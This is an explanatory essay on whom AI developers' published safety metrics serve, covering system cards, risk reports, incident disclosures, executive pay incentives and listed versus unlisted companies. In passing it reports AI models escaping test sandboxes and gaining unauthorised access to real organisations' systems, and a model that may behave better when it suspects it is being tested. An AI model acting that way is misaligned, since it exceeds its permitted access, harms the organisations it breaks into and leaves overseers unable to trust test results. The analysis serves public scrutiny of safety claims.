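# Whom AI developers' published safety metrics serve: managers, investors, regulators or the public

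## What AI developers publish about safety, and for whom

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish safety metrics. These are figures or ratings that describe how dangerous a model is, how well its safeguards work, what incidents it caused, or how much the developer spends on safety. Examples include a score on a hacking test, a risk rating of "low", and a count of break-ins that a model committed. The developers design and run most of the tests and largely decide which results to publish.

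It is hard to say whom the published figures serve. Much of the testing stays inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted, and an outsider who reads ten good scores does not know whether the company ran ten tests or fifty. The scores also depend on how the tests were built. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains unusually plainly that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a particular set of tests, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. The article also says that Anthropic uses the results to help decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards to release with it, and what the next round of safety training and research should cover. Managers, meaning the executives and founders who run a company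 and decide what it publishes, make all of those decisions, and they could make them without publishing anything. It is harder to tell what the same figures do for people outside the company.

### The documents

Most safety metrics reach outsiders through one of five types of document.

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) traces it to the model card, a short note that Mitchell and colleagues proposed to accompany any trained model, giving its intended use and the data behind its test results. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 helped establish the present form. Cards have since grown much longer, and Anthropic's for Claude 4 ran to 124 pages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, opens with ratings of catastrophic risk, then covers hacking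 ability, refusal of harmful requests, and the model's conduct as an agent carrying out computer tasks by itself. Other companies divide the material differently. Google DeepMind spread its case for Gemini 3 Pro over a short model card, a longer report and a supplement on methods, while Meta put its case for Muse Spark into a single report, which it presented as the evidence behind the decision to launch. Samadi writes that a release has to make sense to the public, regulators, developers, researchers, journalists and future users, a list so broad that it leaves open whom any given figure in the card is for.

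A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework and Meta its Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Anthropic has had one since September 2023, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Developers publish frameworks separately from models and revise them when they choose. The version in force defines the ratings in a developer's system cards. Anthropic addresses part of its policy to the rest of the industry, with a first chapter of recommendations for all developers.

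Anthropic also publishes a periodic risk report, which covers its models together. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), a new edition comes out every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition is 186 pages long. Anthropic wrote in the first edition that the report's purpose was to assess how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given what it knows about their capabilities and its own precautions. The report can cover systems that have no system card. In the August edition, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had built an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its Claude Mythos 5.

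Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with a list of changes to the framework since the previous edition, including updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. The company can therefore change the thresholds that are supposed to bind it, and "below the threshold" may mean different things in successive editions. The public versions of the reports are also redacted, so somebody inside the company has a fuller text than the public does. In April 2026 Anthropic authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, to request outside review of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

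AI developers sometimes publish incident reports after something goes wrong. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The report is partly meant for other developers, whom Anthropic urged to search their records too.

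The prospectus, or Form S-1, is the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The company writes it for people deciding whether to buy, and lists risks from AI models as risks to the business, alongside losses and debts. It is the only one of the five documents that a developer writes chiefly for shareholders and other investors who do not run the company.

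### Four kinds of safety metric

Dangerous-capability metrics concern the harm a model could do if nothing prevented it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model with stricter safeguards, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). One of Anthropic's tests measured how many of 1,829 publicly known software flaws a model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A hospital with old software might see that result as a warning, while a security firm might see it as a reason to buy the model. Anthropic advertises Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

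Some metrics of this kind are ratings, which add judgement to the scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the model CB-1, meaning it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judged, with some stated uncertainty, that the model fell short of CB-2, the level at which a model could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon.

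Figures on what a model is inclined to do also describe the danger in the model itself. Anthropic put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that it had deliberately weakened, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, it voiced suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than other recent Claude models did, which Help Net Security also reported. Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could in principle be due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

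Safeguard metrics concern the barriers around the model. Fable relies on classifiers, automatic filters that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most requests for biology research. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a jailbreak is a technique for getting past such barriers). For Fable 5.2, the company reported about 55% fewer blocks than for Fable 5.1, with a fall of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology, and said the safeguards were as robust as before. These percentages measure convenience for customers whose harmless requests were being blocked. They don't show whether the safeguards are as robust, because a laxer filter would also block fewer requests, and the announcement, as Help Net Security reported it, gave no figure for robustness.

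The three break-ins of July are the obvious 2026 example of incidents, but safeguard failures count too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, highlights one from the 186-page report, an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after the fact as a result. Incident counts rise with the effort that goes into looking. Anthropic found its three cases because it went back through its transcripts, and a developer that never reviewed its own could truthfully report that it knew of none.

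Effort metrics cover what the developer puts into safety. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a delay to the company's next generation of models. The Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô reported in *Anthropic hoãn ra mắt mô hình AI mới* that Anthropic had used its own models to search its infrastructure, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security vulnerabilities. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company was also moving dozens of employees from model development to security and monitoring. Neither figure is an amount of money, and both are hard to interpret alone. The vulnerability count may reflect a thorough search or poor initial security, and dozens of employees may be a large or a small part of the teams they left.

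### The readers and their decisions

Outside stakeholders are everyone outside management whom the company's conduct affects: outside owners, customers, regulators and the public. They want different things from a safety metric because they make different decisions.

Outside shareholders can buy, hold or sell shares and vote on directors. A safety metric matters to them as owners when it bears on future lawsuits, lost customers, government bans or late products. On 30 November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks to the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic's shares were up 8% that day, at $99, according to HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, though one day's price cannot show why investors bought.

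Customers decide whether to use a model, which version, and how much to let it do unsupervised. A company that wants an AI agent to read its e-mail can use the figures on prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text the model will read. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every such test in the card. It also reported that Opus 5.5, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards it has in production, refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A customer who read that might add its own filters.

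Regulators can demand further tests, write standards, or restrict a model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out the information regulators would need to do this. The proposal divides the information into development and deployment, risks and harms, and mitigations. Governments would receive all of it, including descriptions of training runs still in progress. Other developers and independent experts would receive only the material on risks and mitigations, and a developer would have to contribute information to receive any. The categories cover much more than developers usually publish in a system card, including near misses, the code and data behind the tests, and occasions when internal procedures failed or the company did not follow them.

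Shareholders and the general public are not among the recipients in that scheme. The public would benefit indirectly, through experts and officials who had read the reports. Yet members of the public also decide for themselves whether to use a product, whether to work for the company, and which laws and candidates to support. Many will never be customers or shareholders of any developer, but the catastrophic risks in the framework documents would still affect them.

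### Three tests

Whether a metric serves a particular reader depends on three things, and it needs all of them.

A metric passes the decision test if its value could change what the reader does. Metrics most often fail because nobody has said which values would be bad. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, made this criticism of the biology results for Mythos 5.2. Expert teams had used the model to draft research plans, and graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model remained below CB-2, and thezvi agreed, but asked what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without an answer, a regulator can see that the figure has nearly doubled but can't tell whether 15 days is close to the CB-2 threshold.

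A figure passes the checking test if the reader can verify it or, failing that, if somebody would punish the company for a false one. Verification usually means third-party assessment, in which people the developer does not employ examine its safety claims. The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Frontier Design and METR (a research group that measures what AI models can do) all tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. Their testing supports the specific results they examined, but it gives much less support to the rest of the card. Where the law punishes false statements, the threat of punishment can substitute for verification, which is one reason to treat a statement in a prospectus differently from one in a blog post.

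The bad-news test is whether the company would have published the metric if the result had been bad. If not, the disclosure is selective. Publishing favourable or harmless results without the unfavourable ones makes the overall picture look better than it is, even though every figure can be accurate. This test is the hardest to apply because it concerns a result that did not occur, so readers have to rely on indirect signs. One good sign is a promise to publish made before the results were in, provided the company keeps it. Another is a bad result in a current document, such as the low refusal rate of Opus 5.5. Anthropic's August risk report provides a further example, raising the company's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents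 in its hacking tests.

Bad figures for an older model are weaker evidence of candour. When Mythos 5's 39% escape rate appeared beside its successor's 3.1% in November 2026, it made the successor look good. The figure would be stronger evidence in a document published when Mythos 5 was the company's newest model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the August report, thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing alarming things it had no duty to reveal, and called the report moderately reassuring on the presumption that the company was not leaving out the worst. Readers cannot directly test that presumption. Developers can also have legitimate reasons to leave things out. A full account of how a model helped with a weapon could help others who want one, and Kolt and colleagues would entrust sensitive reports only to recipients able to keep them secure. A gap in a public document is therefore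 a reason to ask questions, but does not by itself prove concealment.

### Which developers are listed

Most research on corporate disclosure concerns listed companies, whose shares anyone can buy on an exchange. As of December 2026, four of the five developers named at the start belong to listed companies, two of them only since this year.

Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange the next day, and the sale raised $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering to date, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026) reports that the previous record holder, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, raised about $75 billion when it listed on 12 June. SpaceX had taken over xAI in February, according to Income Magazine's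 *SpaceX a încheiat prima sa zi de tranzacţionare*, so people who buy SpaceX shares also get a stake in an AI developer. They have little say in how the company is run, since Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes.

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose predecessor Google listed in 2004. Meta, which runs its AI work in-house, listed in 2012 as Facebook.

OpenAI is still unlisted. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported on 12 September that the company's chief executive had linked the delay to safety concerns. By December, coverage had shifted to the company's finances. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reported that sales were running behind OpenAI's internal targets and that investors had grown more concerned about its finances. OpenAI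 filed confidentially for a listing in June and now plans it for the first half of 2027, according to *傳OpenAI募資受阻 IPO延至明年上半年* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, which cited the Financial Times. Until OpenAI makes that filing public, outsiders can read its system cards, framework and incident reports, but no prospectus.

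## Why managers, owners and the public want different disclosures

In a company with outside shareholders, managers decide what to publish about a business they only partly own. This creates an agency problem, the conflict that arises when one party acts for another but has different interests and better information. Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976) gives the standard account. Suppose a chief executive considers spending $1 million of the company's money on a private jet that is worth $300,000 to him. He won't buy it if he owns the whole company, because he would bear the full $1 million cost, but he will if he owns only 5% of the shares, because his part of the cost is then $50,000.

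Owners can spend money on monitoring managers, and managers can spend money on showing that they deserve trust, for example by paying for an audit. Jensen and Meckling counted both as costs of the agency problem, along with whatever the managers still waste. They argued that share buyers expect the waste and pay less, so a founder about to sell shares bears the cost himself and gains by accepting checks that buyers trust. By the same reasoning, an AI developer preparing to list its shares has a motive to publish safety metrics that outsiders can verify. But that motive is only as strong as the buyers' interest in what the metrics measure, and people who never buy shares don't affect the price.

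### What managers gain by reporting selectively

Managers see safety results before owners do, and research on financial disclosure suggests that pay is one reason they might hold some back. If most of a manager's wealth is in the company's shares, a bad result that lowers the share price costs the manager money. In *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (2009), Kothari, Shu and Wysocki found that share prices fell further on bad news than they rose on good news. They inferred that managers released good news early and held back bad news while it accumulated. An upcoming award of stock options can reverse this incentive, because the share price on the day of the award sets what the executive later pays for the shares. In *CEO Stock Option Awards and the Timing of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures* (2000), Aboody and Kasznik found that chief executives who were about to receive options brought bad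 news forward and delayed good news.

Managers also want to keep their jobs. Healy and Palepu noted in *Information Asymmetry, Corporate Disclosure, and the Capital Markets* (2001) that boards and investors hold managers responsible for the share price, which gives managers a reason to use disclosure to explain away poor performance. Hermalin and Weisbach argued in *Information Disclosure and Corporate Governance* (2012) that a better-informed board can judge its chief executive more accurately, and that chief executives dislike this enough to resist it or want higher pay in return. An AI developer's managers must also consider how regulators will respond. They can proceed as planned if they publish a result well short of a danger threshold, but if a model nearly crossed it, regulators may demand more tests or restrict the release.

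Concern for reputation can lead managers to hide a bad result because it makes them look careless, or to disclose it because getting caught hiding it looks worse. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), and most said they disclosed voluntarily in part to build a reputation for transparency. All of this research concerns earnings, dividends and similar news, so applying it to jailbreak tests is an inference. If anything, managers can be more selective about safety results, because outside auditors eventually check earnings but don't check most safety metrics.

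### Executive pay at AI developers

A company could counter these incentives by making part of its executives' pay depend on safety, as some oil and mining companies do. None of the reported pay terms for the five developers named at the start includes a safety metric.

Anthropic's prospectus provides the fullest information. Dario Amodei received nearly $18 million in 2025, most of it in stock and options, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options*. Anthropic said it aimed to retain its leaders and align their incentives with long-term shareholder value. The awards it granted in 2026 depend on the executive staying and on the public offering going ahead, and NDTV Profit reported no condition about safety. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that Amodei held 1,717,000 unvested share units at the end of 2025, worth about $30.3 million at $17.66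 each. At November's offering price of $83, the same number of shares would be worth about $143 million. His founder's stake, which Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei made $18 million in 2025* suggests could be worth billions, ties his wealth to the share price much more closely than any annual award.

Meta's new executive stock options reward only growth in the company's market value. *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports that the executives, who include the chief technology officer and the chief product officer, each received 653,865 options with exercise prices from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12. The options expire if the share price doesn't reach those levels within five years. If it reaches the highest, which would take roughly a sixfold rise in Meta's market value, three of the executives would each collect about $921 million,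 including their other stock. Robin Ferracone, who runs a pay consultancy, told Fortune (2026) that awards of this type "create undue risk-taking". Meta's spokesperson defended the programme by saying it pays out only if all shareholders benefit.

SpaceX, xAI's owner, has promised Elon Musk a billion restricted shares. Fortune (2026) reported that to receive all of them, he must take the company through 15 market-value milestones, the last at $7.5 trillion, and establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The plan therefore includes a condition unrelated to the share price, but that condition does not concern the safety of xAI's models.

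Less is public about Alphabet and OpenAI. According to a summary on gentic.news, a weak source, the pay package of Alphabet's chief executive is worth up to $692 million over three years, with incentives linked to the company's self-driving and drone-delivery businesses. OpenAI has published no prospectus, but The Decoder reported that OpenAI's stock awards average $1.5 million per employee. The staff who run its safety tests therefore presumably gain when the company's value rises.

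Microsoft, which also develops AI, has the nearest thing to a safety bonus. Its *2025 Proxy Statement* (2025) added a "Security" category to the operational part of its executives' cash bonuses. The change followed high-profile breaches and was, according to GeekWire, the first time Microsoft had used security in setting executive pay. The category covers cybersecurity, not the behaviour of AI models. Shares make up 83% of the chief executive's target pay, and the operational part is 30% of his cash bonus, so all three operational categories together make up at most about 5% of his target pay.

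Companies that tie executive incentives to AI mostly reward its use. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found 58 companies, or 2%, that included AI in executive incentives. One industrial company replaced an environmental and social measure in its bonus plan with a measure of AI adoption, weighted at about 5%. A few companies included managing AI risks in executives' individual goals. Haggerty warns that an adoption target can reward executives for rolling out tools that nobody uses.

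### The two-task model

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that teachers paid by test results may neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. A bonus for a safety score could similarly lead managers to neglect safety work that the score doesn't measure.

A stripped-down version of their model fits an AI developer. Let a1 be a team's effort on a published test, such as a score for refusing harmful requests. Let a2 be its effort on safety that nobody measures, such as looking for kinds of failure that no test yet covers. The team gets a reward of b1 for each unit of the first and b2 for each unit of the second. A bonus formula can supply b1. It can't supply b2, which has to come from conscience, professional pride or fear of an accident. The effort costs the team

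½(a1² + a2² + 2γa1a2),

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, is larger the more the two tasks compete for the same time and people. The team chooses a1 and a2 to make b1a1 + b2a2 minus this cost as large as possible. It adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when b1 = a1 + γa2 and b2 = a2 + γa1. Solving the pair gives

a1 = (b1 − γb2)/(1 − γ²) and a2 = (b2 − γb1)/(1 − γ²).

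The minus sign in the second formula is what matters. A higher reward for the published test reduces effort on unmeasured safety. With γ = 0.5, the results are:

| Reward for the test (b1) | Reward for unmeasured safety (b2) | Effort on the test (a1) | Effort on unmeasured safety (a2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The team in the top row cares about unmeasured safety but puts nothing into it. If the team had not been rewarded for the test, it would have put 0.5 into unmeasured safety. An outsider who saw only the test score would rank the top row first.

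Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes weaken the reward for the measurable task, or give the two tasks to different people. A LessWrong post, *pay risk evaluators in cash not equity*, similarly proposes that the people who judge how dangerous an AI developer's model is should hold no shares that lose value when they find a problem. One reader objected that companies pay in equity because they are short of cash. That may be true of a start-up, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* points out that Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

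The result depends on the sign of γ. If work on the test makes the unmeasured work easier, γ is negative, and rewarding the test increases effort on both. For example, engineers at an AI developer might build a tool for reading thousands of transcripts to produce a published score, then also use it to look for failures that no score covers.

The evidence on which case applies is thin and indirect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each type of research helped a company's reputation, prepared it for regulation or made its products more useful. The largest group, 39% of the papers, was about training models on human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful as well as less offensive. One paper was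 about building deliberately misaligned models to test safety techniques on, and none dealt with the risks of AI systems interacting. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to continue to have little incentive to work on either area.

The model predicts this pattern when γ is positive, but the pattern doesn't establish that one kind of work displaced the other. The sample ends in mid-2024, so it provides little evidence about current research. Companies may also do safety work that they never publish.

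### When owners also prefer silence

The usual remedy for the agency problem is to pay managers partly in shares, so that they gain and lose with the owners. Anthropic and Meta both do this. It leads managers to serve the owners better, but it protects the public only where the owners' interests match the public's.

A hypothetical developer discovers a serious weakness in its safeguards. If it publishes the finding, customers protect themselves in time, but the company loses $100 million in sales. If it says nothing, criminals exploit the weakness and cause $530 million of damage. The victims recover $30 million of that from the company in court.

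| | Cost to the company | Uncompensated cost to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | $100 million | $0 | $100 million |
| Stay silent | $30 million | $500 million | $530 million |

In this example, keeping quiet about the weakness saves the company $70 million and costs everyone else $500 million. A manager who owns 2% of the shares gains $1.4 million from the silence. If the board raises that stake to 10% to align the manager's interests with the owners', the gain rises to $7 million, and the manager has a stronger reason to hide the weakness. The owners would prefer publication only if the courts made the company pay more than $100 million, or about 19% of the damage. The example assumes that readers suspect nothing, and silence would cost the company more if they treated it as bad news.

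Whether managers should keep quiet in such a case depends on what a company is for. AI Safety Book's *Corporate Governance* defines shareholder theory as the view that a firm should maximise shareholder value, and stakeholder theory as the view that it should balance that value against other people's interests. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its directors would therefore have legal grounds for publishing at a loss, but its executives' shares would still fall in value.

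### Why owners and customers might want the bad news

The hypothetical owners care only about one company's immediate profits, but many real owners have wider interests. A pension fund, for example, might own 5% of the developer and 5% of every other listed company. Publication would cost the fund $3.5 million through its stake in the developer, but would save it $15 million if listed companies would otherwise have borne $300 million of the uncompensated damage. The fund gains overall whenever listed companies would have borne more than $70 million of that damage. But it has no financial stake in households, so it gains nothing from preventing harm to them.

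How long an owner plans to keep their stake also affects whether they benefit from silence. Suppose the secret has a 10% chance of getting out each year, and exposure would cost the company another $300 million. The expected cost of exposure is $30 million over one year, which is less than the $70 million that silence saves, but it rises to $81 million over three years and $195 million over ten. An owner who plans to hold for a decade would therefore want the company to publish, even though one who plans to sell next year would not.

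Investors with broad holdings have asked AI companies for more disclosure. CNA's *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* reported on a letter asking Alphabet how it controls governments' use of its technology for surveillance. The signatories managed $1.15 trillion and held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, so Alphabet made up about 0.2% of their assets. The world's largest sovereign wealth fund backed the push, according to Nolan's *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026). At Microsoft, a proposal for a report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services won over 26% of the vote in 2025, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). Shareholders were due to vote on it again on 8 December 2026.

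These investors have had limited success. Alphabet opposed the request and said a further report would be redundant. An earlier human rights resolution at the company won an estimated 11.9% of independent votes but 4.5% of all votes, partly because the founders hold so many votes. The campaigns also concern surveillance and military use more than dangerous capabilities or jailbreaks, and the Alphabet investors argued partly that the company itself risked lawsuits and fines. Other investors want financial information. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but the first initiative it lists is to ask Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle what revenue their AI products bring in.

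Customers may have more influence, since they pay for reliability directly. Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Consistent with this, Fortune reported that Anthropic had by some measures passed OpenAI and Google in business use when investors valued it at $183 billion. A reputation for safety may also help with hiring. Fortune (2024) described the safety researcher Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to much the same job at Anthropic as a sign of this.

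In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) value an AI investment at its expected return minus λσ, where σ is how widely the return could vary and λ is how much the investor dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects $10 million from an AI system, with σ at $6 million and λ at 0.5. The system is then worth $7 million to the bank. If published tests and an outside audit reduce σ to $2 million, it is worth $9 million, and the developer can charge more for it. Insurers could add pressure by charging more to cover poorly tested systems, much as rising premiums have led owners of commercial buildings to replace their roofs.

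This is a good reason to expect disclosure of failures that hurt the buyer, such as an agent that deletes files or leaks data. It is a weaker reason to expect disclosure of harm to third parties. If a criminal uses the same model to attack other people, the bank's expected return doesn't include the cost to them. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that their expected-return calculation omits such costs unless someone explicitly adds them, and they don't claim that market forces alone can protect society.

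The broadest optimistic claim is that the stock market rewards safety. Before Anthropic listed, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* suggested that a premium valuation would show that investors prefer safety to speed. It also predicted that investors would attack the company as too slow if a rival released a stronger model. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to pay less for the shares.

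Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May, but its annualised revenue had also reached $47 billion, up from $10 billion the year before, which could explain the rise without any premium for safety. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by the newsletter writer itbb, uses the same boom to argue against a safety premium. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 and to 1.7 a year later, yet the company's value kept rising, by more than $900 billion. Revenue growth complicates that comparison too, but the published downgrades did not stop investors from paying more for the company.

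## What changes when an AI developer is not listed

Theories about managers and owners mostly assume a listed company. Its owners can sell their shares, which lowers the public share price. They can read its quarterly and annual filings and analysts' work on them. If the managers do badly, a buyer can acquire most of the shares and replace them, or shareholders can sue. An unlisted developer, such as OpenAI today or Anthropic before November 2026, has partial substitutes for these checks. Most of these substitutes operate in private, which affects who needs a published safety metric.

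### Substitutes for the stock market

A listed company's share price can move within minutes of bad news, but an unlisted company gets a new price only when it raises money or insiders sell shares. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion early in 2025 and $183 billion that September, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). Between those funding rounds, Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of longer-serving employees' shares at the earlier round's price, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. If the company had published an alarming test result while that offer was open, no market price would have shown how investors reacted.

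Large investors negotiate information rights to make up for the lack of public filings. A model contract from the US National Venture Capital Association, which many start-ups adapt, gives major investors regular accounts and a budget, and lets them inspect records and question executives, provided they keep what they learn confidential. Other outsiders have to search the filings of companies that do business with the developer. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors found that SpaceX's prospectus disclosed a cloud-computing contract under which Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. However, a reported $6.8 billion deal between Anthropic and the data-centre company CoreWeave appeared in none of CoreWeave's SEC filings. Such filings are also limited to financial matters and don't describe how models behave.

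Analysts study unlisted companies too, but with less information. Before Anthropic's prospectus came out, the data company PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0 and said the prospectus could move that score anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. PitchBook didn't yet know whether the founders would get extra votes.

Hostile takeovers are rare among unlisted companies, because shareholders usually need the company's consent to sell. Investors can instead pay in stages and withhold the next payment. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, some of it conditional on milestones, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, by Augment. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI. The total could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year, but it did so in October. SoftBank's condition concerned the company's legal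 form, but a similar clause could make funding depend on a safety audit.

Investors can also ask for a seat on the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created one in 2023 for investors in its third main funding round and later rounds. A seat is the strongest information right an investor can have, because directors may inspect the company's records, though they must generally keep this information confidential. Shareholders of unlisted companies can also sue directors, but a large investor who wants a place in the next funding round has a reason to settle disputes quietly.

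The standard theory mostly overlooks the power of staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part over safety concerns. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable shares. In this case, private investors and employees protected a manager from directors who no longer trusted him.

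### Whom an unlisted developer's figures are for

An investor who has put billions of dollars into a developer can privately ask its managers for test results. The developer's public safety metrics are therefore more likely to be meant for people who can't do that, including customers, staff, regulators and future investors.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI is the clearest evidence that investors in an unlisted developer can get safety information privately. In the safety policies it published for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, Microsoft described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with OpenAI, that reviewed highly capable models before release. This gave Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, safety information that the public lacked. But Microsoft also sold products built on OpenAI's models, and may have got this access as a distributor rather than as an investor.

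Anthropic's handling of Mythos is similarly ambiguous. Before any public release, the company shared its concerns about the model's hacking ability with 40 organisations and a further 12 technology and finance companies, including Amazon and Google, both Anthropic investors. Scorah and Petras (2026) objected in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that no union or civil society group took part. But the participants' task was to find and fix software flaws, and they also included Apple, so their defensive role explains the invitations better than share ownership does.

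There is less evidence that purely financial investors get such information. The venture capital association's model contract requires a company to share accounts and budgets but doesn't mention safety tests, and it lets the company withhold trade secrets. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which joined Anthropic's September 2025 round, may have had to rely on the same system cards as everyone else. Even directors can struggle to get accurate information. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he lost in May 2026, former board members testified that Altman had misled them, Gioino reported.

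The prediction therefore holds best for investors who are also business partners. With fewer public checks, outsiders have less information to compare with a developer's own account. Fewer checks do not necessarily make a company more dangerous, since workplace injuries fell after private equity firms bought listed US companies.

### Fraud law covers unlisted shares

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, applies to both listed and unlisted shares. Elizabeth Pollman argued in *Private Company Lies* (2020) that large private companies still face little scrutiny for fraud, and called for more public oversight and enforcement.

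In April 2025, prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the AI start-up Nate, which made a shopping app, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed customers' purchases when workers in the Philippines did so by hand, and that the true automation rate was effectively zero. The alleged lie was about what the product could do, but a developer that made up a jailbreak rate to attract investors could face the same kind of charge.

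The rule does less to prevent selective disclosure. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. A developer therefore takes less legal risk by never mentioning a failed test than by publishing nine good results and calling them complete.

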